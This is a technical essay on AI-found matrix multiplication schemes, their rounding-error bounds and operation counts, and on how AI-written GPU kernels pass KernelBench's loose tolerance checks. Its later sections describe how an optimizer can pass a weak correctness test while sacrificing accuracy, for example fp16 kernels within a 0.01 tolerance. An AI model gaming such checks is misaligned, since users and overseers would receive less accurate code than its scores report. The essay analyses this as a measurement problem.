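A finished game proves that the scheme is correct. If subtracting the chosen blocks leaves only zeros, they add up to the original block, so the formulas put every product aᵢₖbₖⱼ in the right entry of C and everything else cancels. This holds for all matrices, including those whose entries are themselves matrices, so the researchers needed no test inputs. AlphaTensor takes its coefficients from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the subtractions involve only whole numbers and rounding cannot affect the check.

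The game doesn't account for rounding error, which affects anyone who later runs the scheme in floating-point arithmetic. A cell that goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 ends in the same state, with the same reward, as a cell that goes from 0 to 8 and back, although larger numbers leave larger errors when they cancel. The growth factor E can be calculated from the columns that AlphaTensor writes, but the reward depends only on the number of columns.

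One design choice did favor accuracy. AlphaTensor plays most of its games in a randomly changed basis, for variety, and then converts the result back. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only bases for which whole-number coefficients stay whole numbers after conversion, partly for numerical stability. The converted schemes have coefficients between −4 and 2. This range limits how large the intermediate numbers can get but doesn't favor the more accurate schemes within that limit. The paper lists numerical stability among the metrics "that we did not consider here".

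### Fourteen thousand schemes with 49 multiplications

AlphaTensor reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for several matrix sizes. It multiplies 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 matrices with 76 multiplications instead of 80. For 4 × 4 matrices it found a scheme with 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and nothing needs rounding. The researchers tried to convert its 47-multiplication schemes to ordinary arithmetic by changing some of the 1s to −1s, and a logic solver proved that this cannot work.

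For 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did no better than Strassen's scheme applied twice, which uses 49 multiplications. But it found more than 14,000 schemes that also use 49, and no change of basis or reordering turns one into another. In their supplement, Fawzi and colleagues report the schemes' values of E and of Q, the prefactor that counts roundings. The table adds the error bound relative to the classical method for one use of each scheme on large matrices. This is about E/16 because each scheme cuts the matrices into four blocks per side.

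| Schemes with 49 multiplications | Nonzero coefficients | Q | E | Error bound, relative to classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's, applied twice | 432 | 24 | 144 | 9 |
| AlphaTensor's, full range | 455 to 636 | 23 to 39 | 136 to 1,046 | 8.5 to 65 |

One scheme has Q = 23 and E = 136, which gives it a slightly lower error bound than Strassen's scheme applied twice. AlphaTensor found it without any reward for accuracy. At the other end of the range, the scheme with E = 1,046 can lose about six bits, compared with about three for Strassen's. Applying each scheme again to the blocks widens the gap between their error bounds from a factor of about 7 to about 53.

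These figures are guarantees, not measured errors. Judging by the experiments of Ballard and colleagues on smaller schemes, the difference between 136 and 144 is probably too small to notice in practice, but a sevenfold difference is large enough to notice.

D'Alberto's mixture of Strassen variants is more accurate than the best of AlphaTensor's schemes. It has E = 96 with the same 49 multiplications, because D'Alberto designed it for a low error bound. AlphaTensor's search produced thousands of schemes without taking accuracy into account, and none had an E close to 96.

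The day after publication, Brown (2022), a numerical specialist, quoted the figures on a mailing list for the matrix library BLIS and called the supplement "far more interesting than the paper". He also thought the speedups were modest, because earlier work on Strassen's method had gained more than 10% on ordinary processors.

### Paying for run time

Those speedups came from a second version of AlphaTensor, which added measured run time to the reward. It looked for the fastest way to multiply two matrices of size 8,192 on one particular chip, either an NVIDIA V100 GPU or Google's TPU v2. Each matrix was cut into 16 blocks, and the chip's standard routine multiplied the blocks. At the end of a successful game, AlphaTensor received an extra reward of

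5 × (time of Strassen's scheme applied twice / time of the new scheme − 0.8).

An increase of 0.2 in the ratio of times raised the bonus by 1, the same reward as for saving one multiplication. AlphaTensor received the bonus only for exact schemes, and only late in training, once it could already find schemes with few multiplications.

When Fawzi and colleagues timed a single scheme repeatedly in the usual way, its apparent advantage over Strassen's ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the GPU kept changing its clock speed. They therefore timed the two schemes in alternation and used the median ratio. They repeated the measurement for the most promising schemes on up to 17 machines. Each timing covered six matrix multiplications in a row, each using the previous result. The benchmark recorded the total time but did not check the output.

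On the TPU, the winning scheme was 10.3% faster than the standard routine at size 8,192, while Strassen's scheme applied twice was 6.6% faster. The new schemes use as many multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but they run faster because the compiler can merge more of their operations into single steps.

The researchers reported no accuracy measurements for these run-time schemes, which would be useful for two reasons. Schemes with more nonzero coefficients tend to have higher Q and E, so a reward that favors dense schemes may also favor inaccurate ones. Also, the usual error bounds require n × u to be below 1, but the TPU experiments used bfloat16, where it is 32 at size 8,192. The true error may still be small if the chip adds in a longer format, as many do, but the theorems can't show this, so it would have to be measured.

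### Does leaving out accuracy drive it down?

AlphaTensor's count of multiplications is a proxy, or stand-in, for what its users want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model in which a proxy that omits something does active harm. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a machine is told to improve only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so they must satisfy a limit C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

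If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content and whose owner cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The value to the owner is the sum of the four. None can fall below 0, and their squares may add up to at most 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. A machine told to maximize only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.07 and lowers the others to 0. Its proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, rises from 10 to 14.1, while the owner's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

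An attribute at its minimum is not necessarily a disaster, so the main theorem gives the condition under which the total loss has no limit. If, for every level of value to the person, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's value below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can avoid this loss. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold, because each further gain in the proxy is worth less to the person while the sacrifices keep growing.

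Part of the history of fast multiplication suggests a tradeoff between accuracy and a low multiplication count. By Miller's theorem, fast methods cannot keep the componentwise error bound, and in most schemes known by 2016, a lower count came with a looser normwise bound.

The spread in E among AlphaTensor's 49-multiplication schemes doesn't fit the model, under which the search should end with the least accurate scheme its coefficients allow. Instead, E ranges from 136 to 1,046, and one scheme beats Strassen's on both measures. The shared-resource condition fails here because the number of multiplications changes only in whole steps, and nobody has shown that a scheme with E = 1,046 is any closer to 48 multiplications than one with E = 136. Giving up accuracy at a fixed count brings no benefit, so the differences in E are unselected variation.

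Even when no trade-off forces a loss of accuracy, most arbitrarily chosen schemes will probably be less accurate than Strassen's. His scheme is unusually accurate for its number of multiplications, and the range of E extends much further above 144 than below it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this kind of waste. They show that if a machine may destroy an omitted attribute for almost no gain, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. To get more useful results, they assume an "efficient" machine, which lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. AlphaTensor isn't efficient in this sense, because its reward doesn't penalize needless losses.

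One remedy they analyze is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is easy for matrix schemes. A rule that rejects any scheme with E above 144 would keep at least one of AlphaTensor's discoveries and add no multiplications. Their other remedy is for the person to keep revising the proxy during the work, which is roughly what users of AlphaTensor's successor, AlphaEvolve, do. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system to valid solutions.

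The model fits better when the metric is run time, which can fall by any small amount. Dropping the correction from Kahan's summation, or storing numbers in a shorter format, makes a program both faster and less accurate. A search that rewards only speed therefore selects for such losses of accuracy, rather than merely failing to penalize them.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48th multiplication

When AlphaEvolve took up the same problem in 2025, it rewrote a program that searches for schemes, rather than writing the columns of a scheme directly as AlphaTensor had. Google DeepMind's white paper describes the initial program as a standard numerical search for coefficients, much like Brent's of 1970.

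The evaluator ran each new version of the search program several times on each of a set of matrix sizes, with different random starting points. It scored the version on the lowest number of multiplications reached for each size and the share of runs that reached it. Including the share helped because most changes to the program don't produce a new record, but a program that reaches the old one more often is still an improvement.

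A numerical search ends with coefficients such as 0.4998, which only approximately satisfy the equations for a correct scheme. The evaluator therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before it assessed the result. The rounded scheme can be checked exactly, because every term in the equations is a multiple of 1/8. A scheme for 4 × 4 matrices must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each cell of AlphaTensor's block.

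The winning search program resulted from 15 successive changes. It adds random noise to the coefficients to escape dead ends, and it gradually increases a penalty for coefficients that are far from integers or half-integers. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the number Brent had tried to reach before he ran out of computer time. Applied recursively, the scheme needs about n^2.792 multiplications instead of Strassen's n^2.807. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in total, including a reduction from 66 to 63 for multiplying 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 matrices.

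The score did not include accuracy. The evolved program does slightly penalize large coefficients, and a comment in the code labels this penalty "stability". That could mean the stability of the search, since searches of this type can drift toward schemes whose coefficients grow without limit. Smaller coefficients also tend to lower E, so the penalty may have helped accuracy. But the evaluator never calculated E or ran the scheme on floating-point matrices, so a version without the penalty would have scored higher if it had found schemes with 48 multiplications more often.

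People commented on the omission as soon as the result appeared. In *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a discussion on the Julia programming language forum, an early commenter pointed out that AlphaEvolve had no measure of numerical stability and predicted that errors would grow badly in the scheme without corrections that would slow it down. Another participant doubted that this matters for language models, which tolerate numbers with as few as four bits. Researchers have since tested the prediction and worked on more accurate versions of the scheme.

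Participants in the same discussion also raised a problem with the number 48. It counts only the multiplications between a combination of entries of A and a combination of entries of B. The scheme's coefficients include 1/2, i/2 and (1 + i)/2, where i is the square root of −1, and multiplying by these also takes work. A program can avoid the fractions by doubling all the coefficients and dividing each of the 16 results by 8 at the end. For a 4 × 4 matrix of plain numbers, that makes 48 + 16 = 64 multiplications, as many as the classical method uses, and many more additions. The scheme saves work only when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying two blocks then takes far more work than multiplying a block by a constant. This is the standard count in the field, and reducing it lowers the exponent, but a reader who takes "48 scalar multiplications" literally would wrongly expect a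 faster routine for small matrices.

AlphaEvolve could also have optimized for accuracy, because it accepts several scores at once. Google DeepMind found that optimizing for extra scores often improves the main one, perhaps because it keeps a wider variety of programs in the pool. Adding E to the evaluator would have taken a few lines of code and almost no time compared with the search.

### The exponent record of August 2026

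AlphaEvolve also contributed to more theoretical work on ω, the smallest exponent that any method can approach as matrices grow without limit. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Such bounds come from a long proof with many adjustable numbers, and choosing better numbers lowers the bound. The researchers restated the problem so they could solve a larger version of it, designed a new optimization method, then had AlphaEvolve refine that method.

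The record lasted about two months. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) presents OpenAI's proof that the exponent ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for complex matrices. On November 24, OpenAI claimed in a preprint that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which would mean that no method can do better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the preprint's proof as only partly machine-checked. If this proof holds, it refutes the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2.

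These results concern how operation counts grow, and they do not supply a program whose rounding errors anyone could measure. The older theorems still apply. The theorem of Demmel and colleagues implies that a normwise stable method exists for every exponent above 9/4, and Miller's implies that no method with an exponent close to 9/4 can have a componentwise error bound.

### How Google checked the production code

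The white paper also describes four uses of AlphaEvolve in Google's systems, where a mistake would have been expensive, and each use had a different safeguard.

| Component | What the search improved | How Google checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Use of spare capacity in a simulator | The rule only ranks machines that can already run the job; engineers tested it on recent workloads the search had not used |
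| Matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini | Run time on TPUs | The search could change only how the kernel divides the work |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Chip area and power use | Verification that the changed circuit still worked correctly, plus review by the chip's designers |
| FlashAttention on GPUs | Run time | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then review by experts |

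For the job-scheduling rule, numerical accuracy hardly matters, since a slightly wrong ranking still picks a machine that works. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's short formula to a neural network partly because engineers can read the formula, debug it and predict what it will do, none of which the score measured.

The kernel for Gemini, Google's family of language models, multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that picks the tile sizes for matrices of any shape. It searched on half of the shapes that Google's programmers used and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

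Google DeepMind describes this kernel as correct by construction because the tile sizes don't change the mathematical operation. That makes the two kernels equal in exact arithmetic, but their floating-point results may differ, because tile sizes can affect the order in which the chip adds up the terms of each entry, and therefore the rounding. The effect is likely to be small, and splitting a long sum into more parts often makes it more accurate, but the white paper reports no comparison of the two kernels' errors.

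The white paper describes a numerical test for only one of the four, FlashAttention. AlphaEvolve edited instructions that the compiler had already generated and optimized, so a change could easily break the code. After each change, the evaluator ran the new code and the original on random inputs and compared the outputs. Accuracy was therefore pass or fail, and a candidate gained nothing from being more accurate than required. Google DeepMind doesn't state how large a difference between the outputs it permitted.

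Random inputs can also miss the cases in which a numerical program fails. Experts who reviewed the final version removed much of that risk by confirming that the code was correct for all possible inputs, which no number of random tests could have shown. This worked for one important kernel that runs on a vast scale, but it requires scarce specialists, who must repeat it for every new version.

Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to its customers. Its *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells them to start from working code and define the metrics they want to improve. Customers write the evaluator, including any test of accuracy. They can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity, and use the grade as an additional score or to reject programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, the system tracks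 properties such as program length and complexity by default, but it uses them to keep the pool of programs varied, not to favor simpler ones.

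## Repairing the 48-multiplication algorithm, 2025 to 2026

AlphaEvolve's scheme for 4 × 4 matrices was of little use for matrices of real numbers. Its coefficients include i, so the blocks generally become complex after one step of recursion, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Saving one multiplication in 49 doesn't make up for that at any practical size. A month later, three researchers in Grenoble and Lille published an equivalent scheme without complex numbers. In 2026 they published a more accurate one that still uses 48 multiplications.

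### Removing the complex numbers

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, start from a change of basis like the one that produced variants of Strassen's scheme, but with three invertible matrices, U, V and W:

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W.

As before, the transformations can go straight into the scheme's coefficient tables, and the number of multiplications stays the same.

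Such a change of basis can introduce complex numbers unnecessarily. Let U be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and i, and let V and W be identity matrices. Strassen's first product, (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), then becomes (a₁₁ − i a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂). The new scheme is correct and has seven multiplications, but its complex numbers make it a poor choice for real matrices. Dumas and colleagues asked whether AlphaEvolve's scheme was complex for the same reason, in which case another change of basis would remove the complex numbers.

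U, V and W contain 48 unknown entries in total, but the scheme's symmetries made the search much smaller. Some changes of basis only reorder the 48 products. Applying these symmetries to one product generates 16 of the 48, and applying them to a second generates the other 32. The new change of basis therefore only had to make those two products rational, along with the four symmetries that generate the rest. A change of basis with only 0, ±1 and ±i as entries met these conditions. The resulting scheme divides only by powers of two, which causes no rounding. The same approach removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication scheme for 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 matrices.

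This doesn't work for every scheme. In 2024, Igor Kaporin announced a different complex scheme with 48 multiplications. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives a systematic method for finding rational equivalents of a complex scheme or proving that none exist, and proves that no real scheme is equivalent to Kaporin's. A search that counts multiplications ranks Kaporin's scheme and AlphaEvolve's equally, although only AlphaEvolve's leads to a practical method for real matrices.

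### Two ways to measure the inputs

The growth factor E used so far belongs to an error bound that measures A and B by the max-norm, the size of a matrix's largest entry. Dumas and colleagues also measure A and B by the 2-norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. In both cases, the error is the largest error in any entry of the product.

The growth factor for the 2-norm uses the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients instead of the sum of their absolute values. A factor such as a₁₁ + a₂₂ then counts as √2 instead of 2, so the total for Strassen's entry c₁₁ falls from 12 to 2 + √2 + √2 + 2, or about 6.83.

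Long sums therefore look much worse in the max-norm than in the 2-norm. One product in the rational scheme starts from a signed sum of all 16 entries of A, which counts as 16 in the max-norm and 4 in the 2-norm. The 16 is correct for the worst case, where the entries are equally large and their signs match the coefficients. If the entries are independent random numbers that average zero, the sum is typically about four times as large as one entry.

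The table compares one 4 × 4 step, which means two levels of recursion for a 2 × 2 scheme. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic first used the 2-norm in this way in *Strassen's algorithm is not optimally accurate* (2024), and the table includes a seven-multiplication scheme from that paper. The figures are taken or derived from their 2026 paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*.

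| Scheme | Multiplications | Growth factor, max-norm | Growth factor, 2-norm on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd's variant, applied twice | 49 | 324 | 64 |
| Strassen's, applied twice | 49 | 144 | 46.6 |
| The 2024 scheme, applied twice | 49 | 306 | 35.6 |
| First rational version (2025) | 48 | 288 | 38.2 |
| More accurate version (2026) | 48 | 148 | 25.5 |

The first rational version is twice as bad as Strassen's scheme in the max-norm, a loss of one bit per step, but slightly better in the 2-norm. The 2026 version nearly matches Strassen's scheme in the max-norm and beats every other scheme in the table in the 2-norm. The 2024 paper's title is also compatible with Bini and Lotti's finding that Strassen's scheme has the smallest growth factor of its kind, because that finding is based on the max-norm.

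None of these figures applies to AlphaEvolve's original algorithm, which uses complex numbers. A change of basis can raise or lower the growth factor, so the 288 may come from the particular change that removed the complex numbers.

### Searching for the smallest growth factor

The 2026 version came from a search over changes of basis, starting from the first rational version. The search minimized a simpler quantity than the growth factors in the table. For each of the 48 products, take the 2-norm of its coefficients in A, in B and in C, and multiply the three. The sum over all products is

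γ₂ = Σᵣ ‖uᵣ‖₂ ‖vᵣ‖₂ ‖wᵣ‖₂.

This total is easier to minimize than the max-norm growth factor because it varies smoothly with the coefficients. The growth factor has a kink wherever a coefficient passes through zero or a different output entry becomes the worst one. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic had developed the approach for fast schemes in general, including the 2 × 2 schemes and one for 3 × 3 by 3 × 6 matrices, in *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication* (2025).

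The first rational version has a γ₂ of about 210.5. The search reduced it to 64(1 + √2), or about 154.5, which Dumas and colleagues give as the minimum achievable from this scheme by changing basis.

Many schemes share that minimum, because rotations and reflections do not change the 2-norm of a list of coefficients. In a second stage, the researchers applied random sequences of simple reflections to look for schemes with more zero coefficients, which usually need fewer additions. This reduced the number of additions without changing the accuracy measure.

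The max-norm factor fell from 288 to 148 even though the search did not minimize it directly, so a 48-multiplication scheme with a factor below 144 may well exist. For now, an algorithm with 49 multiplications still has the best max-norm guarantee. D'Alberto's mixture of Strassen variants has a factor of 96, so its bound is about 0.6 bits tighter than the 2026 version's.

### Six levels of recursion at n = 4,096

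Since 4,096 = 4⁶, a matrix of that size allows six 4 × 4 steps before only single numbers remain. The dominant part of each error bound is the sixth power of the growth factor times the unit roundoff. In double precision, the dominant parts are:

| Scheme | As a multiple of the largest entries of A and B | As a multiple of the 2-norms of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's, 12 levels | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
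| First rational version, 6 levels | 6.3 × 10⁻² | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| More accurate version, 6 levels | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first rational version's bound is 64 times looser than Strassen's in the max-norm but 3.3 times tighter in the 2-norm. The 2026 version's bound is 18% looser than Strassen's in the max-norm and 38 times tighter in the 2-norm.

Which column gives the tighter bound depends on the matrices, because the second column's smaller numbers are multiplied by 2-norms, and a matrix's 2-norm can be far larger than its largest entry. If every entry of A and B is 1 or −1, each has a 2-norm of 4,096. The 2-norm bound is then 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ times 4,096², or about 0.5, so the max-norm bound of 0.0012 is over 400 times tighter. If A and B each have a single 1 in every row and zeros elsewhere, their 2-norms are 64. The 2-norm bound is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about nine times tighter than the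 max-norm bound. Both bounds hold for every pair of matrices, so a user can take whichever is smaller.

Few programs would recurse this far. With a single 4 × 4 step on top of the classical method, the first rational version can lose about 4.2 bits relative to the classical bound. The 2026 version and two levels of Strassen's algorithm can each lose about 3.2 bits.

### Random matrices

Dumas and colleagues then measured the largest error in the product of random matrices whose entries followed a normal distribution. The two growth factors make different predictions for this experiment. From most to least accurate, they rank the schemes as follows:

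| Rank | By max-norm growth factor | By 2-norm growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strassen's | More accurate version |
| 2 | More accurate version | The 2024 scheme |
| 3 | First rational version | First rational version |
| 4 | The 2024 scheme | Strassen's |
| 5 | Winograd's variant | Winograd's variant |

The measured errors followed the 2-norm ranking, and the 2026 version was the most accurate at almost every size. Even the first rational version had smaller errors than Strassen's scheme, although its max-norm factor was twice as large.

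The result is good evidence for matrices with normally distributed entries, but the 2-norm should predict well for such matrices. Their entries are as often negative as positive, so long sums partly cancel. Matrices of probabilities or pixel values have no negative entries. In 2016 experiments by Ballard and colleagues, two good schemes were practically tied on entries of both signs but differed on positive ones. Anyone multiplying nonnegative matrices would want to repeat the test with their own data.

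The Julia forum commenter had predicted that errors would grow badly in AlphaEvolve's scheme. That was wrong for the scheme's rational versions on matrices with balanced signs. The first rational version does lose accuracy compared with Strassen's scheme in the worst case, as measured by the max-norm. A change of basis then recovered almost all of that loss while still using 48 multiplications.

### The additions that the score left out

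AlphaEvolve's score also ignored additions. A 4 × 4 step needs 48 block multiplications and some number t of block additions, subtractions and scalings. If T(n) is the total number of operations for size n, then

T(n) = 48 T(n/4) + t (n/4)².

Each level has 48 times as many blocks as the one above it, and each block has a sixteenth as many entries, so the work spent on additions triples from one level to the next. With full recursion the total is

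T(n) = (1 + t/32) n^2.792 − (t/32) n².

The leading constant is therefore 1 + t/32. Calculating every sum in the first rational version separately would take 1,216 operations per step, for a leading constant of 39. A program that calculates shared partial sums once and reuses them needs only 315, for a constant of 10.84.

In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues reduced this number much further in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4×4×4⟩ algorithms into practice*. They again searched over changes of basis, this time for schemes that need few operations. The version with the fewest nonzero coefficients, 624, took 230 operations. Another had 760 nonzero coefficients but took only 204 operations, because 30 of its coefficient lists contain a single nonzero entry. On the input side, such a list requires no additions, since the scheme uses one entry of A or B unchanged. Finding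 the shortest program for a given scheme is NP-hard, so the software combines several heuristics and may not have found the shortest one.

A program can go below 204 by converting A and B once at the start into a form in which the scheme's sums are shorter. It stays in that form throughout the recursion and converts the result back at the end. *Matrix multiplication, a little faster* (Karstadt and Schwartz, 2017) used this technique to lower the leading constant of Winograd's variant of Strassen's method from 6 to 5, although people had generally believed that 6 was optimal.

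| Version with 48 multiplications | Other operations per step | Leading constant |
|---|---|---|
| First rational, every sum separate | 1,216 | 39 |
| First rational, shared sums | 315 | 10.84 |
| Fewest nonzero coefficients | 230 | 8.19 |
| Most single-entry lists | 204 | 7.375 |
| The same, in a converted form of equal size | 173 | 6.41 |
| The same, in a larger converted form | 96 | 5.67 |

A score that counts multiplications is identical for every row, although the arithmetic for very large matrices differs by a factor of almost seven.

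The leading constant doesn't measure memory use or performance on small matrices, and the version with the lowest constant has drawbacks in both. Its larger converted form uses 24 blocks to represent the 16 blocks of each input, and 32 for the output. If a program converts everything at once over six levels, each 4,096 × 4,096 input grows from 16.8 million numbers to 191 million, and the output has more than a billion before it is converted back. The conversions also add arithmetic, so this version takes 285 operations for a single 4 × 4 product, compared with 252 for the 204-operation version and 112 for the classical method.

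### When 48 multiplications beat 49

With full recursion, the 48-multiplication scheme gains a factor of 49/48 on Winograd's variant at every 4 × 4 step, or about 2.1%. It needs enough steps to make up for its larger leading constant. If the constants are c and c′, the leading terms are equal after

L = ln(c/c′) / ln(49/48)

steps, at a matrix size of 4ᴸ. For c = 7.375 and c′ = 6, that is ten steps, or a size of about a million.

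| Version with 48 multiplications | Winograd's variant | Size at which 48 wins |
|---|---|---|
| First rational, 10.84 | 6 | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 204 operations, 7.375 | 6 | 1.06 million |
| Larger converted form, 5.67 | 5, also converted | 4,500 |

One matrix with 1.06 million rows and columns fills about nine terabytes in double precision. A size of 4,500 is ordinary, but that figure ignores the conversions and other lower-order terms. With them included, 65,536 is the first power of four at which the 48-multiplication scheme does less arithmetic. The second row also slightly favors the 204-operation version, because Dumas and colleagues mention a 4 × 4 version of Winograd's variant with a constant of 5.73. Compared with that variant, the 204-operation version does less arithmetic only above a size of about 24 million.

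These sizes assume recursion down to single numbers, which practical programs avoid. If a program instead takes one 4 × 4 step and then uses the classical method on m × m blocks, the 204-operation version saves one block multiplication, or about 2m³ operations, over the best 49-multiplication version. It also needs 48 more block additions, which add 48m² operations. It therefore uses fewer operations overall once m exceeds about 25, which is a matrix size of only about 100.

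The gain is then at most 2%, and counting operations overstates the scheme's advantage because additions are slow on modern machines. A processor has to fetch two numbers from memory for each addition, while a block multiplication reuses every number many times. If an addition therefore takes 50 times as long as an operation inside a multiplication, the break-even size rises to about 4,800. Dumas and colleagues claim no measured speedup and leave running-time tests to future work.

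### Cost and accuracy together

The University of Lille's online catalogue of matrix multiplication schemes lists the most accurate version and the one with the fewest operations as separate schemes, with leading constants of 9.19 and 7.375. The accurate scheme first needed 284 operations besides its 48 multiplications. Later improvements reduced this to 262, still 58 more than the other scheme. With full recursion on large matrices, the accurate scheme needs 25% more arithmetic than the other. Using it also raises the matrix size at which 48 multiplications beat Winograd's variant from about a million to nearly three trillion.

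Conversion almost closes this gap. In a converted form, the accurate scheme has a leading constant of 5.75, which is 1.5% above the 5.67 of the scheme with fewer operations. Counting only leading terms, the converted accurate scheme needs fewer operations than the converted form of Winograd's variant for matrices of size about 12,000 and larger.

Schwartz, Toledo and colleagues showed more generally in *Alternative basis matrix multiplication is fast and stable* (2026) that converted methods can be optimized for operation count and error bound together. This is possible because the conversion and the shorter sums together form the same scheme as before, so a designer can choose a scheme for its accuracy and then look for a form of it that uses few operations. The theory isn't fully settled, because Dumas and colleagues could not reproduce the proof that conversion leaves the growth factor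 unchanged. Their own measurements still support the practical conclusion, since in their tests with random matrices, a converted form of the accurate scheme, with a leading constant of 7, was about as accurate as the ordinary form.

The October paper compares its new versions by nonzero coefficients, additions, scalings and leading constants, but not by growth factor. The 204-operation scheme is related to the accurate scheme by a change of basis, so its growth factor could be anywhere above the minimum. A computer could calculate it from the published coefficients in a fraction of a second.

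## AI-written GPU kernels and loose tolerances, 2025

Anyone can verify a matrix multiplication scheme exactly by expanding its formulas. GPU kernels have loops, memory accesses and rounding, so checking them this way is rarely practical. Researchers who used language models to write kernels in 2025 instead compared each kernel's output with a reference output on a few random inputs. The difference this check allows, called the tolerance, determines how much accuracy a kernel can give up for speed.

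### KernelBench

Much of this work used *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Level 1 has 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks. A language model receives the PyTorch code and must return a faster version, usually with kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs.

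The benchmark runs both versions on five sets of random inputs, all of one fixed shape. The original tolerance was 0.01, according to *The FM Agent* (2025), which tested a code-optimizing system on some of the tasks. If y is an entry of PyTorch's output and ŷ is the same entry from the new kernel, the check requires

|ŷ − y| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 |y|.

One bad entry in any of the five runs fails the kernel. If it passes, the benchmark times it over 100 runs and divides PyTorch's average time by the kernel's to get the speedup. A model's overall score is

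fast_p = the share of tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds p.

fast₀ is the share of tasks for which a model writes a correct kernel, and fast₁ is the share for which that kernel is also faster than PyTorch. In February 2025, even the best models had a fast₁ below 20%. A kernel that barely meets the tolerance counts as correct, just like one that agrees with PyTorch to seven digits.

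In its launch post, *KernelBench*, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab looked forward to a kernel that "handles edge cases, is numerically stable, and runs at near-peak hardware utilization". The benchmark's correctness check reveals little about edge cases because it uses five ordinary random inputs, and little about numerical stability because it allows a tolerance of 0.01.

To justify using only five inputs, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs, and the extra inputs did not change whether any kernel passed. Fifty kernels passed on every input, and the 19 that returned wrong values did so on every input. This suggests that five inputs are enough to catch a kernel that is wrong everywhere. But a kernel that fails on 1% of inputs would still pass all five about 95% of the time, and an optimizer that tries thousands of kernels has many chances to find one. More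 inputs do not help either if they all have the same shape and come from the same distribution.

### A dot product in half precision

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory traffic and gives a kernel access to the GPU's fastest arithmetic units. To see what this does to accuracy, take a dot product of 4,096 terms,

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆b₄₀₉₆,

where the inputs are single-precision random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a kernel rounds every input to half precision (fp16), then multiplies and adds in single precision. Its error builds up as follows:

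1. Rounding an input to fp16 typically changes it by about 0.0002.
2. Each product contains two rounded inputs, so its error is about √2 times as large, or 0.0003.
3. The errors are as often positive as negative and partly cancel. Over 4,096 terms they grow by a factor of √4,096 = 64, to about 0.019.

The terms themselves also partly cancel, so the exact result is typically around 64 or −64. The original tolerance allows a difference of 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65 for a result of that size, about 35 times the kernel's error. A plain single-precision loop would have an error of about 0.00007, so the kernel is about 250 times less accurate and still passes.

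It doesn't always pass. A dot product of positive and negative numbers sometimes comes out close to 0, where the check allows a difference of only 0.01, so about 1% of such dot products fail. A task with a single output would still pass all five runs about 19 times out of 20, but a matrix product with 65,536 entries would almost certainly fail, since every entry has to pass.

With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, all the results are close to 1,024 and this problem disappears:

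| Inputs | Typical size of result | Typical error from fp16 inputs | Allowed at tolerance 0.01 | Allowed at tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 | 64 | 0.019 | 0.65 | 0.0065 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1,024 | 0.006 | 10.3 | 0.10 |

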